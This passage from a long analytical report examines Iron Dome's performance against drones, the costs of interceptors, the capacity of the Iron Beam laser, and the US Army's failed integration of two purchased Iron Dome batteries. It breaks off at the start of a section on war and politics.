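| Israel, from Iran, June 2025 | Not given | Not given | Over 99% |
| US compound in Baghdad, 10 March 2026 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Kuwait, 20 March 2026 | 25 | 15 | 60% |

All Israel News compares Israel's interception rate of about 80 percent against drones with about 90 percent against rockets, but the two rates have different denominators. The rocket rate excludes rockets heading for open ground, while the drone rate counts every drone that came down in Israel as a failure. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF investigates drone interception failure after Hezbollah attack on Golani base* (2024) notes that far fewer than the 221 drones counted as failures struck populated areas or hurt anyone. However, a pilot can steer a drone towards something valuable, so a drone that gets through probably does more harm on average than a rocket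 that gets through.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to give The Signal drone interception rates for the 2026 war. The small counts in the table come from attacks that made the news, so they overrepresent attacks in which something was hit.

### Drones on a cable

Many small drones are controlled by radio, and a defender can jam the signal. In the round of fighting that began on 2 March 2026, Hezbollah for the first time used quadcopters that trail a thin optical fibre back to the operator, who steers using live video from the drone's camera. Russia and Ukraine had already used such drones in large numbers. Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann (2026), in *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection*, quote an Israeli military source who put the cable's length at 15 km or more. The drone emits no radio signal that a defender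 could jam or trace to the launch point. The cable's main weakness is that wind or another drone can tangle it.

*Hezbollah adopts a new weapon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an Israeli official suggested Hezbollah turned to these weapons because Israel was stopping its larger rockets and drones. On 13 April, one carrying nearly 2 kg of explosives crashed in a backyard in Kiryat Shmona, about 2.4 km from the border. The explosives failed to go off, and no siren had sounded.

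Most of the attacks targeted soldiers. Drones killed at least 12 soldiers in Lebanon between March and late June, a third of Israel's dead there, according to *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat* (Diamond, 2026). Soldiers usually first noticed a drone by its sound, three or four seconds before it struck, when it was about 100 m away, assuming a speed of 30 m/s.

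Hezbollah's footage also shows a drone striking an Iron Dome battery. The footage is evidence of a hit, but it comes from the attacker and doesn't show how much damage the drone did. Armstrong had acknowledged that guided weapons would make the batteries worthwhile targets.

### Sensors, guns and interceptor drones

Ran Kochav, who used to command Israel's air defences, told the Associated Press that Israel had enough firepower against drones and that the key was early detection. He said cameras that pick up changes in light and microphones that recognise the sound of propellers already existed, but the military hadn't deployed them widely along the northern border. A line of microphones 1 km in front of a position would give 33 seconds' warning of a drone at 30 m/s. Shai Kurianski, whose company sells software for combining such sensors, told Diamond that 20 to 30 seconds would make the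 results "completely different". Microphones have a short range, so covering a long border takes many of them.

On 30 June 2026 the Israel Ministry of Defense announced that Iron Dome, with upgrades for handling heavy fire, had passed tests against simulated rockets, cruise missiles and drones. The tests also connected the Iron Beam laser to Iron Dome's BMC. Neither this announcement nor the one about the March 2025 swarm test gives the number of targets or hits, so outsiders can't judge the results. More capacity should help against a swarm of winged drones that the radar has already found, but it does little against a quadcopter that flies between houses.

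Israeli companies have offered cheaper weapons for short distances. Breaking Defense (2025) describes trials in which Elbit Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries paired sensors with a 30 mm cannon, and other firms showed drones that attack drones. An interceptor drone's advantage over a gun or a Tamir is that its operator can look at the target before striking. An interceptor flying at 60 m/s behind a target flying at 50 m/s takes 50 seconds to close the last 500 m, and in that time its camera can show whose drone it is. But the interceptor has to be in the air nearby already, or fast enough to catch up.

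In a US Army test at Yuma in June 2024, more than 40 drones converged on a defended area in each session while nine systems tried to sense and identify them, according to the Army's *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration*. The Army also uses M-LIDS in the field, a pair of armoured vehicles with sensors, jammers and weapons, which can engage drones that the C-RAM gun can't reach.

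Israeli troops in Lebanon have relied mostly on simpler defences, such as shotguns and hundreds of thousands of square metres of netting. The army had tested over 100 countermeasures by mid-August (Crissy, 2026, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops*), but that weekend a drone seriously wounded an officer and two soldiers at 2:30 a.m. In November Israel and the United States announced a joint trial of about 20 more systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel, US test 20 systems for shooting down advanced drone threats* reports that Hezbollah's small drones had killed or wounded more Israeli soldiers that year than several hundred Iranian ballistic missiles. The drones mainly targeted soldiers in the field, who lacked the shelters and sirens that protect people in Israeli cities.

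## The cost of an interception and the Iron Beam laser

Before Iron Dome entered service, critics complained that its Tamir interceptors cost far more than the rockets they would stop. The usual measure of this mismatch is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends per projectile stopped divided by what the attacker spends per projectile. Suppose crews fire two $50,000 interceptors at each rocket they engage, stop 90 percent of those rockets, and face rockets that cost $800 each. The defender then spends about $111,000 per rocket stopped, and the ratio is 139.

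Interception can be worth its price even at a ratio that high, because the defender is paying to avoid damage, and a rocket's price is a poor guide to the damage it would have done. An $800 rocket does almost no damage if it lands in a field but can kill a family if it hits their home. The ratio also leaves out many of the attacker's expenses and losses, such as smuggling, launchers and crews killed in air strikes.

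### What a rocket and an interceptor cost

Neither side publishes its prices. The usual figure for a homemade Qassam is about $800, and a factory-made Grad costs several thousand dollars. The Algemeiner (2012) put the Qassam at "only a few hundred dollars", while a column in The Jerusalem Post from about the same time gave $1,000.

Estimates for the Tamir vary more. The Algemeiner gave $50,000 and the column $62,000. Gatestone Institute cites $25,000 to $40,000, while Heritage Foundation's *Israel and the Iron Dome System* gives more than $100,000. Israel Hayom's *The cost problem of Iron Dome and the solution* (2019) gives about $80,000. In July, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (Greenberg, 2026) gave roughly $50,000. Four months later, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* gave "tens of thousands of shekels", which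 is at most $33,000 at three shekels to the dollar.

Some of this spread comes from how development costs are counted. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Technology and Terror*, the $50,000 figure included them. For example, $200 million in development costs would add $50,000 to the cost of each missile if 4,000 were made, but only $10,000 if 20,000 were made. The article's forecast that the price would fall to $5,000 or less doesn't match the 2026 figures. Some of the spread probably comes from confusing one weapon with another. Scoop's 2007 critique *Anti-Rocket Defense*, which calls Iron Dome "Iron Cap", mentions a $100,000 interceptor, but that interceptor belonged to Magic Wand, the project that became David's Sling.

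The Forward's *Iron Dome Rocket Shoot-Downs Cost $30M* reports that the Israeli government put the cost of the 421 interceptions of November 2012 at $25 million to $30 million, or $59,000 to $71,000 per rocket stopped. If crews fired 500 Tamirs, as the Washington Institute's figures indicate, each cost $50,000 to $60,000. If they fired two at every rocket they destroyed, each cost $30,000 to $36,000. These rough estimates suggest that $100,000 per Tamir is too high for 2012, unless the government left something out of its total.

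### Pedatzur's argument and Rafael's reply

In 2010 Reuven Pedatzur, the military journalist who later publicised Postol's 5 percent estimate, argued that Iron Dome cost far too much compared with the rockets it would face. He reasoned that Palestinian groups could damage Israel's finances as well as its towns by launching very large numbers of Qassams. Rafael replied that he had exaggerated the problem, because Iron Dome ignores rockets that pose no threat, and that the lives saved would be worth the money.

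The first half of the reply is true but does little to help Rafael's case. If one rocket in four is threatening, attackers spend $3,200 to make the defence engage once, and the ratio in the opening example falls from 139 to 35. Crews may also have to engage more than one in four. Shapir (2013) reports in *Lessons from the Iron Dome* that groups in Gaza fired 173 rockets during the fighting of March 2012. Iron Dome engaged 73 of them and shot down 56, so it ignored 58 percent of the rockets rather than the 75 percent assumed above.

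The Jerusalem Post column gave a better answer to the fear of bankruptcy. It estimated that the 73 attempted interceptions cost $4.5 million, at $62,000 each, out of an annual defence budget of $16.3 billion. This assumes one Tamir per rocket. If crews used 2.2 for each rocket destroyed, as the Washington Institute's figures suggest, the total was $7.6 million, still less than 0.05% of the budget.

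A long war costs more. In December 2026 Daniel Gold, who started the Iron Dome programme and now heads the ministry's research directorate, said that Israel had faced around 35,000 rocket, mortar and missile attacks from Gaza and Lebanon in three years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel advancing Arrow 4, Iron Beam laser, microwave anti-drone systems*. If a quarter were threatening and crews fired two Tamirs at each, Israel used 17,500 Tamirs. They would have cost $875 million at $50,000 each, or $1.75 billion at $100,000. Even the higher total comes to $580 million a year, or 3.6 percent of the 2012 defence budget. At $800 a rocket, the attackers would have spent $28 million. Pedatzur was right about the ratio, but Israel could afford to spend 30 or even 60 times as much as the attackers.

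### The summer of 2014, counted both ways

The 735 interceptions of the 2014 war cost $73.5 million at $100,000 each. If each of the 4,594 rockets and mortar shells cost as little as a Qassam, together they cost $3.7 million, so on the cost-exchange view Israel paid about twenty times as much as its attackers.

On the other view, the $73.5 million should be compared with the losses it prevented. Armstrong estimates from damage claims that the interceptors averted $42 million to $86 million of property damage and prevented 122 to 250 deaths and injuries. The table compares the two views under different assumptions about the Tamir.

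| Tamirs per interception and price | Defender's bill | Bill compared with attackers' | Bill compared with damage averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at $50,000 | $36.8 million | 10 times | $5–49 million less |
| One at $100,000 | $73.5 million | 20 times | Between $31.5 million more and $12.5 million less |
| Two at $100,000 | $147 million | 40 times | $61–105 million more |

In the first row, the interceptors cost less than the damage they prevent to buildings and cars alone, though the attackers still spend only a tenth as much as the defender. In the last row, the interceptors cost more than that damage, and the difference is about $240,000 to $860,000 for each death or injury prevented. Most governments would probably accept that price, and the ground offensive of the same summer cost far more for each casualty it prevented. Including the 70 rockets that Iron Dome engaged and missed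 would add about a tenth to the interceptor cost in each row.

The comparison still favors Iron Dome in two ways. It leaves out the batteries, of which Israel had nine in 2014. At published prices of $50 million to more than $100 million each, they cost between $450 million and $900 million or more before firing anything. The comparison also uses a favorable year. Armstrong's damage claims for 2012 suggest that the interceptors averted at most $6.9 million of property damage, about a quarter of what the government said it spent on them. However, neither view includes the wages and business that a town loses when people stay in shelters, and nobody has measured how much of that loss the interceptors prevented.

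### When the ratio does decide

American officials once made the cost-exchange ratio a condition for building missile defences. In the 1980s the arms negotiator Paul Nitze proposed that a defence must be "cost effective at the margin". In the Heritage Foundation's paraphrase, the defender has to be able to add an interceptor for less than the enemy pays to add a missile. Otherwise the enemy can offset each new interceptor more cheaply by building another missile.

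That test makes sense between two countries with similar budgets, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, each willing to spend whatever it took. It is much less useful for Israel and Hamas, because Israel is so much richer. The ratio would start to matter if Israel's enemies could spend about a thirtieth of what Israel can. Hezbollah came closest, with a stockpile of perhaps 120,000 rockets in 2018. If a quarter of those were threatening, firing two Tamirs at each would cost $3 billion at $50,000 apiece, a large sum but one a country at war could find.

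Finding 60,000 missiles would be harder. Suppose factories make 300 Tamirs a month and an enemy fires 100 rockets a day, a quarter of them threatening. If crews fire two Tamirs at each threatening rocket, they use 1,500 a month and the stock falls by 1,200. A stock of 6,000 would then last five months, whether a Tamir costs $20,000 or $100,000. Price matters only in the years before the war, when a cheaper missile lets a country store more of them, because missiles ordered after the war starts arrive much later. Moshe Patel, who heads Israel's missile defence organisation, told the Israel Ministry of Defense in June 2026 that it was working to speed up interceptor production in both Israel and the United States.

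### How Iron Beam works

A weapon that needs no missile would avoid this limit. Iron Beam, which Rafael developed with Elbit Systems, runs on electricity, unlike the chemical Nautilus. Its fibre lasers, which amplify infrared light in thin glass strands, have a total output of about 100 kilowatts.

A radar finds the target and a thermal camera locks on to it. The system then sends out hundreds of narrow beams, each about as wide as a coin. The air bends some of them off course. A telescope picks up the reflection of a beam that has struck the target, and the system steers the others to the same spot. The combined light heats the spot until the structure fails and the target comes down. Rafael uses the name adaptive optics for its method of correcting the distortion. Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026) lists it among the main parts of the weapon, along with the thermal imager and the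 targeting system.

Greenberg gives four to five seconds for this, from the moment the system locks on, and a range of up to 10 km. The time can't be the same at every distance, because a beam spreads even in perfect air. The smallest spot it can make has a diameter of about 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ telescope width. For light of about 1.07 micrometres and a telescope 45 cm wide, the spot is 2.9 cm across at 5 km and 5.8 cm at 10 km. The same power therefore covers four times the area at 10 km as at 5 km, and heats each part of it a quarter as fast.

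Haze makes the difference larger. If it removes a tenth of the light in each kilometre, 59 percent gets through to 5 km and 35 percent to 10 km. Because the spot is also wider at 10 km, a target there heats about seven times more slowly than one at 5 km. Ran Kochav, the former air defence commander, said in Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?* in March 2026 that the system fires "at very short ranges" and is sensitive to fog, dust storms and clouds.

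The electricity for a laser shot is cheap. According to Yehoshua Kalisky, a laser specialist at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, only 30 percent of the energy becomes light. At that efficiency, a five-second shot at 100 kilowatts takes about 1.7 megajoules of electricity, or just under half a kilowatt-hour, which costs a household perhaps ten cents. The other 70 percent becomes heat, so the laser has to get rid of about 230 kilowatts while it fires. Kalisky told Globes that the cooling gets larger and more complicated as the power rises.

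### Ten targets a minute

Like Nautilus, Iron Beam can heat only one target at a time. If each target takes five seconds, and the turret needs another second to turn and lock on to the next, the laser can deal with ten targets a minute. The total it can stop depends on how long the targets stay within range. The table assumes clear air and, in the laser's favor, the same five seconds of heating at any distance.

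| Attack | Time within reach | Targets one laser can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rockets with a 20 km range, all arriving together | 25 s | 4 |
| Drones at 50 m/s, visible from 10 km | 200 s | 33 |
| Drones at 50 m/s, appearing over a ridge 5 km away | 100 s | 16 |
| Quadcopters at 30 m/s, first seen at 500 m | 17 s | 2 |

The 25 seconds for the rockets comes from the drag-free flight path used earlier. A rocket on that path is within 10 km of a laser beside its target for the last 28 seconds of its flight, and the laser should finish firing at it about 3 seconds before it lands, while it is still roughly a kilometre up.

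In the earlier example, a volley of 40 threatening rockets overwhelmed an Iron Dome battery that could engage ten at once. A single laser would stop four of them. At a few dollars a shot, this would cost less than $20, an excellent cost-exchange ratio, but the other 36 rockets would land. Stopping all 40 would take ten lasers close enough to defend the same town, on a clear day. Israel Hayom's 2019 claim that cheaper lasers could deal with multiple rocket barrages does not account for how few rockets each laser can stop.

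Kalisky said that the Americans are trying to reach 500 kilowatts with similar technology. Five times the power would cut the heating time from five seconds to one, but the turret would still need one second per target, so the laser would stop 30 targets a minute instead of 10. It would also have to shed more than a megawatt of heat.

The time limit also changes V, the value of what a shot uses up, in the earlier firing rule. For a laser, V is close to zero when the sky is quiet, so the crew may as well shoot at anything hostile. During a volley, V is the value of six seconds of beam time, and a crew that uses them on a harmless camera drone may fail to stop the next rocket from hitting a house. An operator with both a laser and a launcher therefore has to choose between them, so it matters that Iron Beam can work through Iron Dome's BMC. According to Greenberg, the June 2026 tests aimed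 to let commanders switch between missile and laser based on the threat, weapon availability, and cost. The original plan, according to Globes, was to prefer the laser for every low-flying threat.

### A cheap shot from an expensive machine

The "few shekels" that officials quote for an interception is the marginal cost of one more shot from a laser that Israel already has. The laser costs tens of millions of shekels, according to Globes, and development cost billions more. Kochav accepted that a shot might cost no more than a can of cola, but said Israel would have to invest billions of shekels and deploy the system along all its borders for it to be that effective.

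If a laser costs 50 million shekels and a Tamir 150,000 ($50,000 at three shekels to the dollar), the laser has to replace about 330 Tamirs to recover its price, before counting crews, repairs or development. Israel's smaller lasers shot down about 40 drones in the autumn of 2024. At that rate, and with one Tamir saved per drone, a laser would need about eight such campaigns to break even. A much heavier war or a shortage of Tamirs would shorten that time.

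The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that the air force says it needs 14 batteries for the laser to make a significant difference. If each battery is one laser at the assumed price, 14 would cost 700 million shekels. With a 10 km range, they could cover at most 4,400 square km, about a fifth of Israel, and less in hazy weather. They could therefore strengthen the defence of a border or a few cities, but the rest of the country would still depend on missiles.

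### What it has shot down

Rafael unveiled Iron Beam at the Singapore Airshow in February 2014. The first successful tests against drones, rockets and mortar shells that the ministry announced took place in spring 2022. The laser also gained a reputation it had not earned. Soon after the attack of 7 October 2023, videos that supposedly showed it shooting down rockets spread online, and fact-checkers investigated them, including Tuquero in *Did Israel use its laser weapon ‘Iron Beam’*. A forged clip of a beam destroying one salvo after another circulated again in March 2026. Globes pointed out that the real beam is invisible from a distance.

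Smaller lasers were used in combat before Iron Beam was ready. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD, Israeli Air Force, and Rafael Reveal* (2025) reported that air force crews had used prototypes to intercept "scores" of threats, and described Iron Beam as a more powerful system still in development. Later reports put the number at around 40 Hezbollah drones in October 2024. TWZ's *Israel’s Iron Beam Laser Air Defense System Has Downed Enemy Drones* calls the weapon an interim version of Iron Beam, which helps explain why people credit the full system with these kills. Yuval Steinitz, Rafael's chairman, said in August 2025 that a single device, the company's smallest, had shot down dozens of drones in Lebanon and in the June war with Iran, according to JNS's *Israel becomes first nation to deploy ‘historic’ laser defense system* (2025). He spoke of "exceptional success rates", but neither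 he nor the ministry gave the number of attempts.

The ministry announced in September 2025 that Iron Beam had finished its trials, in which it intercepted rockets, mortar shells, aircraft and drones. The ministry handed the first system to the air force on 28 December. Its director general, Amir Baram, said many others were already in production, according to EDR Magazine's *Rafael Delivers 1st operational High-Power Laser System Iron Beam to the IDF* (2025), and Steinitz declared the beginning of "the era of high-energy laser defense".

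Hezbollah joined the war two months later, on 2 March 2026. Ynetnews' *Video appears to show first combat use of Israel's Iron Beam* reported footage of what looked like a laser destroying a drone over the northern border that night. The military didn't confirm it. On 12 March it acknowledged that it was not using Iron Beam regularly, and Globes described the laser's use in the campaign as negligible. Helicopters and even soldiers with assault rifles shot down drones that had crossed the border. Globes reported that the system was then limited to drones, although it had destroyed rockets in trials, so it could have helped against only part of the attack. According to figures that JNS took from the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, 67 percent of what Hezbollah fired on 6 and 7 March was rockets and 32 percent was drones.

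The official explanation for the delay has shifted. In May the air force blamed the small number of batteries. In August, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) cited a senior defence official as saying that the military had received only one system, which was still not operational. Rafael said it needed adjustments, although Steinitz had expected the process to take a few days. Zomer also reports that the ministry had ordered no more units and suggests tight budgets as a possible reason. This seems to conflict with the two-billion-shekel production and procurement deal that the ministry signed in late 2024, unless the official meant orders beyond that deal. When Globes asked Gold about the delay in September, he said that it didn't depend only on his side.

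The shortage of batteries explains why one laser made little difference to a national defence, but the one Israel had was still not operational eight months after delivery, so the technical adjustments were probably at least as important.

By November the Jerusalem Post's sources expected wider use of lasers by the end of the year, still alongside Iron Dome, but thought it could take several years for Iron Beam to become the main short-range defence. No public evidence from 2026 confirms that the full-size system has shot down a rocket in combat, and the March video is the best evidence that it has shot down a drone. In December Gold reported progress on high-powered microwave weapons, which Elbit and Rafael are both working on as another way to counter swarms. These weapons disable drones with electromagnetic waves.

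## The US Army's purchase of Iron Dome

The US Army ordered two Iron Dome batteries in 2019 for about $373 million. It wanted to connect them to an American network in which any radar can direct any launcher, but it couldn't because it didn't control their software, and it hardly used them. Israel, by contrast, could link Iron Beam to Iron Dome's BMC because Israeli companies control the software of both systems.

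### Two batteries by order of Congress

The Army's defences against rockets and shells belong to the Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC) programme, which began in 2004. By 2018 Congress was unhappy with the programme's pace and direction. It was already helping to pay for Israel's Iron Dome batteries. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability System* (2026) describes two laws that required the Army to deploy four batteries of a medium-range defence, two in 2020 and two in 2023. The batteries were meant mainly to shoot down cruise missiles, which are small uncrewed jets that fly low and steer all the way to the target.

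The Army compared several systems, and a colonel told Janes that Iron Dome offered the best value in cost, schedule and performance. In August 2019 the Army signed a contract for 12 launchers with their radars and command posts. Each launcher holds 20 Tamir missiles, so a full load is 240. Doug Bush, the Army's acquisition chief, later said the Army had almost two basic loads (Janes, 2023), which would be just under 480 missiles if a basic load fills every launcher. At $50,000 to $100,000 each, those missiles would cost about $24 million to $48 million. Most of the $373 million therefore paid for launchers, radars, command posts and support. The Army could not connect much of this equipment to its own.

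*Israel leasing two Iron Domes from US*, an article on the popular military site We Are The Mighty, gives the price and dates the deliveries to September 2020 and January 2021. The contract dates from 2019, which Overt Defense's *The End For US Army Iron Dome Procurement?* (2020) mistakenly gives as the year the batteries arrived.

Iron Dome was an odd choice for this job. It saves interceptors by firing only at rockets predicted to hit a defended area, but that prediction works poorly against cruise missiles and drones, which can turn. The Army was buying a radar, a launcher and a missile, and had little use for the calculation that made the system famous.

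### Any radar, any launcher

The Army's network is the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS). In older air defences, each radar served only its own launchers. IBCS merges tracks from different radars into one picture and lets a crew fire whichever launcher is best placed. HigherGov's *IAMD Battle Command System*, a summary of Army budget documents, lists "Plug and Fight" kits that connect each radar or launcher to the network. With four types of radar and five of launcher, connecting every pair directly would take 20 interfaces, while a common network would need nine.

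Low-flying targets show why the Army wanted this. Suppose a cruise missile approaches a base at 240 m/s, hidden from the base's radar by a ridge 5 km away. It arrives 21 seconds after clearing the ridge. The defence needs 21.5 seconds, using the earlier allowances for an Iron Dome crew (five seconds to track, two to plan, four and a half to decide and ten for the Tamir's flight), so the interception would come too late. A radar beyond the ridge that detected the missile 30 km from the base would give 125 seconds' warning. If its track reached the launcher, the crew could launch a Tamir before the missile cleared the ridge.

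A shared picture also prevents waste. Suppose ten missiles approach two batteries that can each engage five. If the batteries can't communicate and each picks five at random, on average both will fire at 2.5 of the missiles and neither will fire at another 2.5. A network would assign each battery a different five, so all ten would be engaged.

The access the Army needed depended on how closely it wanted to connect Iron Dome to the network. The details of the negotiations aren't public, so the table gives the general engineering logic.

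| Connection | What it allows | What the Army would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared map of the sky | Crews avoid friendly aircraft and targets that others are engaging | An agreed message format |
| Outside tracks sent to Iron Dome's BMC | Iron Dome's radar knows where to look | A documented input to the BMC |
| Outside tracks used to launch and guide a Tamir | Launchers can fire at targets that their own radar can't see | Changes to the fire-control software, by the Army or by Rafael |

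The last row describes "any radar, any launcher". It affects the system's internal workings the most, because the battery's own radar and BMC normally do this work together.

### The source code

The Jewish Press, relaying a Times of Israel report of March 2020, wrote that Israel had supplied engineering information but declined to provide the source code the Army said it needed. Source code is the text programmers write. Customers usually receive only the compiled version, which a computer can run but people can't easily read or change.

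General John Murray, who ran the Army's modernisation command, told Congress that month that interoperability, cybersecurity and other problems had left the Army with "two stand-alone batteries that will be very capable, but they cannot be integrated". In an interview with Breaking Defense (2020) he said it would be "exceptionally difficult" to make Iron Dome work with the Army's own Sentinel radar. He did not want two more batteries if stand-alone ones were the best the Army could get.

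Seven months after signing the contract, the Army had not established that getting the code would let it integrate Iron Dome. When Breaking Defense asked Murray whether the Army could connect the system if Rafael provided the proprietary data, he answered, "We don't know yet." Accounts of the dispute often treat the code as the whole obstacle. *US Army Suspends Iron Dome Adoption*, Dahlgren's note for CSIS, attributes to Murray the view that the Army could not integrate the system without the code.

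Security is a better reason than integration for wanting the source code. Engineers can connect two programs through a documented interface without reading the code of either, but they can't be sure a program is free of flaws or hidden access without examining it. A compromised battery operating alone endangers only the area it defends, while one connected to IBCS could feed false tracks to other units or give an intruder a way into the network.

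Israel also had reasons to withhold the code. It presumably contains the rules that determine which rockets the system fires at, and anyone who stole it could plan attacks around them. Rafael was competing with American companies for Army contracts. In 2020 Henry Obering, a retired general and former head of the US Missile Defense Agency, proposed a compromise. Trusted officials would work on the integration through escrow accounts, which would hold the sensitive material without releasing it to the wider Army. Defense News' *Israel intends to share data for weaving Iron Dome* (2023) reports that by June 2023 the two armies were taking steps to tie the batteries into the US Army's main programme, so some form of access was negotiable.

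Rafael maintained that it could do the work itself. Pini Yungman, one of its executives, said the company had "a very detailed plan" to connect Iron Dome to IBCS and demonstrate it in New Mexico in early 2021. He acknowledged that the batteries then on their way to the Army were the Israeli version with small adjustments and could not yet connect to IBCS.

The Army would not adapt its network either. Bruce Jette, its acquisition chief at the time, told Breaking Defense that competitors for the permanent system would have to show that they could communicate with IBCS, "which I will not change". He had a reasonable argument, since rebuilding a network around every new weapon would defeat its purpose.

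### An interim defence that stayed in storage

The Army dropped its plan for the second pair of batteries in March 2020, and Congress later waived the requirement. Jette urged Rafael to enter the Tamir in the contest for the permanent system instead. In August 2021 soldiers reportedly fired Iron Dome at eight targets simulating cruise missiles. Hitting all eight would not have resolved Murray's complaint, which was about the network.

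That same month the Army chose the Enduring Shield launcher, from the Alabama company Dynetics, over the entry from Rafael and its partner Raytheon. Enduring Shield fires the AIM-9X Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile that fighter aircraft also carry, and receives target data from Sentinel radars through IBCS. The September 2021 contract covered 16 prototype launchers and 60 interceptors.

The Army made little use of its two Iron Dome batteries. It sent one to Guam, the American island in the western Pacific, for an exercise that lasted two weeks, according to Federal Times' *Israel may buy back Iron Dome air defense batteries* (2023). In January 2023 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that both batteries would go to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, but that the Army had not decided whether to deploy them (*Army fielding 2 Iron Dome batteries at Joint Base Lewis-McChord*, 2023).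 An opinion writer quoted by Defense News called them a "standalone niche capability" and thought the Army did not know what to do with them.

On 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas attacked Israel, an Army general said both batteries were operational. On 11 October, senators asked the administration to send them to Israel, and it agreed on the 24th, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025). In Breaking Defense's *Army's Iron Dome batteries on 11-month lease with Israel* (2023), Bush said Israel would lease the equipment for 11 months for a "small amount of money" and that the two sides could extend the lease. He also said Israel might keep the batteries and pay for them. Israel then had ten batteries of its own, so the two leased batteries increased its total by a fifth.

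It is unclear what happened after the 11 months. HigherGov's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Inc 2-I*, another summary of Army budget text, still mentions the lease, but neither government seems to have announced a return or a sale.

### Enduring Shield in late 2026

Enduring Shield took longer to field than Iron Dome, the interim system it replaced. The Army expected to field its first Enduring Shield battalion in fiscal 2026, which ended that September, and plans to have nine by fiscal 2033. Preparations to defend Guam had already delayed the programme by at least eight months. The first launchers were due to leave for the island in the last quarter of 2026, and all 20 were due there by mid-2027.

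Trevithick (2026), in *One Of These Missiles Is Set To Be The Army's Next Mid-Tier*, writes that the system gives the Army its first medium-range air defence in decades. The public test evidence is limited, though. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, judged one demonstration on only two live missile flights because it did not analyse the simulated phase. Another flight test, with several targets, never took place. The unit completed 22 of 52 planned reloads because the reload vehicles kept failing. The Army had refused more Iron Domes partly on security grounds, but at that point it had tested its own system's launcher against cyber attack and not the whole platoon with its links to radar and command post. More cyber tests were to follow.

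The Army is also buying few missiles for each launcher. In April 2026 it ordered 53 launcher systems for $617.2 million, according to Defense Daily's *Leidos' Dynetics Receives $617.2 Million Army Order*. For fiscal 2027 it requested 96 launchers and 504 AIM-9X missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army reveals major missile air defense build up in FY2027 budget*. Each launcher holds 18 missiles, so 504 would fill 28 of the 96. Existing stocks may make up some of the difference.

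The AIM-9X does not cover every target either. The Army wants another missile that can stop low-flying supersonic cruise missiles, and in October 2026 it reopened the competition to companies it had already eliminated. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Tamir among the missiles the Army is testing for IFPC, but gives no results. The Army had intended two cheaper weapons to work alongside the missile launcher: a laser, and a microwave weapon for use against swarms of small drones. It gave up the laser in September 2026 and planned no more purchases of the microwave weapon.

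### The Marines buy the parts

The Marine Corps also wanted a defence against cruise missiles, but it used only parts of Iron Dome. Its Medium-Range Intercept Capability (MRIC) combines the Israeli launcher, mounted on a trailer, and a smaller version of the Israeli BMC with the Corps's own equipment, reportedly including its radar. In May 2020, two months after Murray's complaint, the Marines told Janes that the Army's concerns were not holding them back (*USMC continues Iron Dome evaluation, no outstanding cybersecurity or integration challenges*, 2020).

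The Army wanted IBCS to direct the launcher, which meant replacing or opening the Israeli control software. The Marines kept that software between their equipment and the missile, so Rafael only had to make it accept their data. This was much easier, but it ties the Marines to an Israeli component that other American launchers don't use. They seem to have accepted that dependence because they wanted a small system for their own forces.

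According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Marines reportedly test Iron Dome-based defense system in Guam* (2026), Israel delivered the Marines' first Tamirs in May 2026, and the Corps tested the system on Guam from 22 June to 1 July. The article calls this the first deployment of Tamir launchers beyond the American mainland, but the Army had already taken its own battery to Guam, so it was a first only for the Marines.

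*US Marines reportedly deploy Iron Dome-based system in Guam* (Wagenheim, 2026) reports that the Corps plans to equip three battalions through 2028. It also says the exercise was meant to test the Tamir against Chinese medium-range ballistic missiles. That is doubtful, since Israel leaves such missiles mainly to Arrow.

### Tamirs from Arkansas

The Marines will also use SkyHunter, Raytheon's American version of the Tamir. Rafael and Raytheon had expected their plant in East Camden, Arkansas, to start producing missiles in 2025. It opened that November and cost $63 million, up from the $33 million announced two years earlier. Russak-Hoffman (2026) reports in *Arkansas-made Iron Dome interceptors Israel bound on Oct. 7 anniversary* that the plant's first Tamirs left for Israel in October 2026. Its monthly production capacity is still unproven.

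At the ceremony, Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defence organisation, said that Iron Dome had made more than 12,000 successful interceptions. If that is close to the full total since 2011, Iron Dome has intercepted at most 30 percent of the 40,000 rockets fired since October 2023, although Rafael's chairman claimed it had intercepted "most" of them.

### Interceptor, interface or terms of sale

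The Tamir missile is the least likely cause of the Army's problems with Iron Dome. In April 2016, three years before the purchase, an Army launcher at White Sands fired a Tamir that destroyed its target, so the missile could work from American equipment. The Marines are buying it, and the Army hasn't ruled it out. It is unclear how well the Tamir would work against advanced cruise missiles, and Dahlgren lists this among the Army's doubts in 2020. The AIM-9X must have similar limits, since the Army is looking for a second missile.

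The interface failed, as the Army could have foreseen. Israel had built Iron Dome for its own crews and network, and the batteries offered in 2019 were finished products. IBCS was not yet complete. In the spring of 2020, Defense Daily's *Official* still described it as the Army's future command system, and the general in charge of missile defence confirmed that entrants in the coming contest would have to connect to it.

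The terms of sale were mostly to blame. The Army agreed to buy complete batteries before securing the access it wanted, which left it little to bargain with except a second order it no longer wanted to place. Congress's 2020 deadline also left little time to negotiate. If the contract had withheld part of the price until a Tamir hit a target using an IBCS track, the problem would have emerged before delivery. The Army applied much the same test to every competitor two years later.

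None of this explains why the batteries stood idle. Congress had asked for a stopgap, and a battery that works alone can still guard an airfield until the permanent system arrives. The Army could reasonably object that an unconnected battery is a hazard to friendly aircraft and that two batteries are expensive to crew and supply. But those were reasons to choose a site with little air traffic, and Israel's experience suggests that the hazard is manageable.

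## Effects on war and politics

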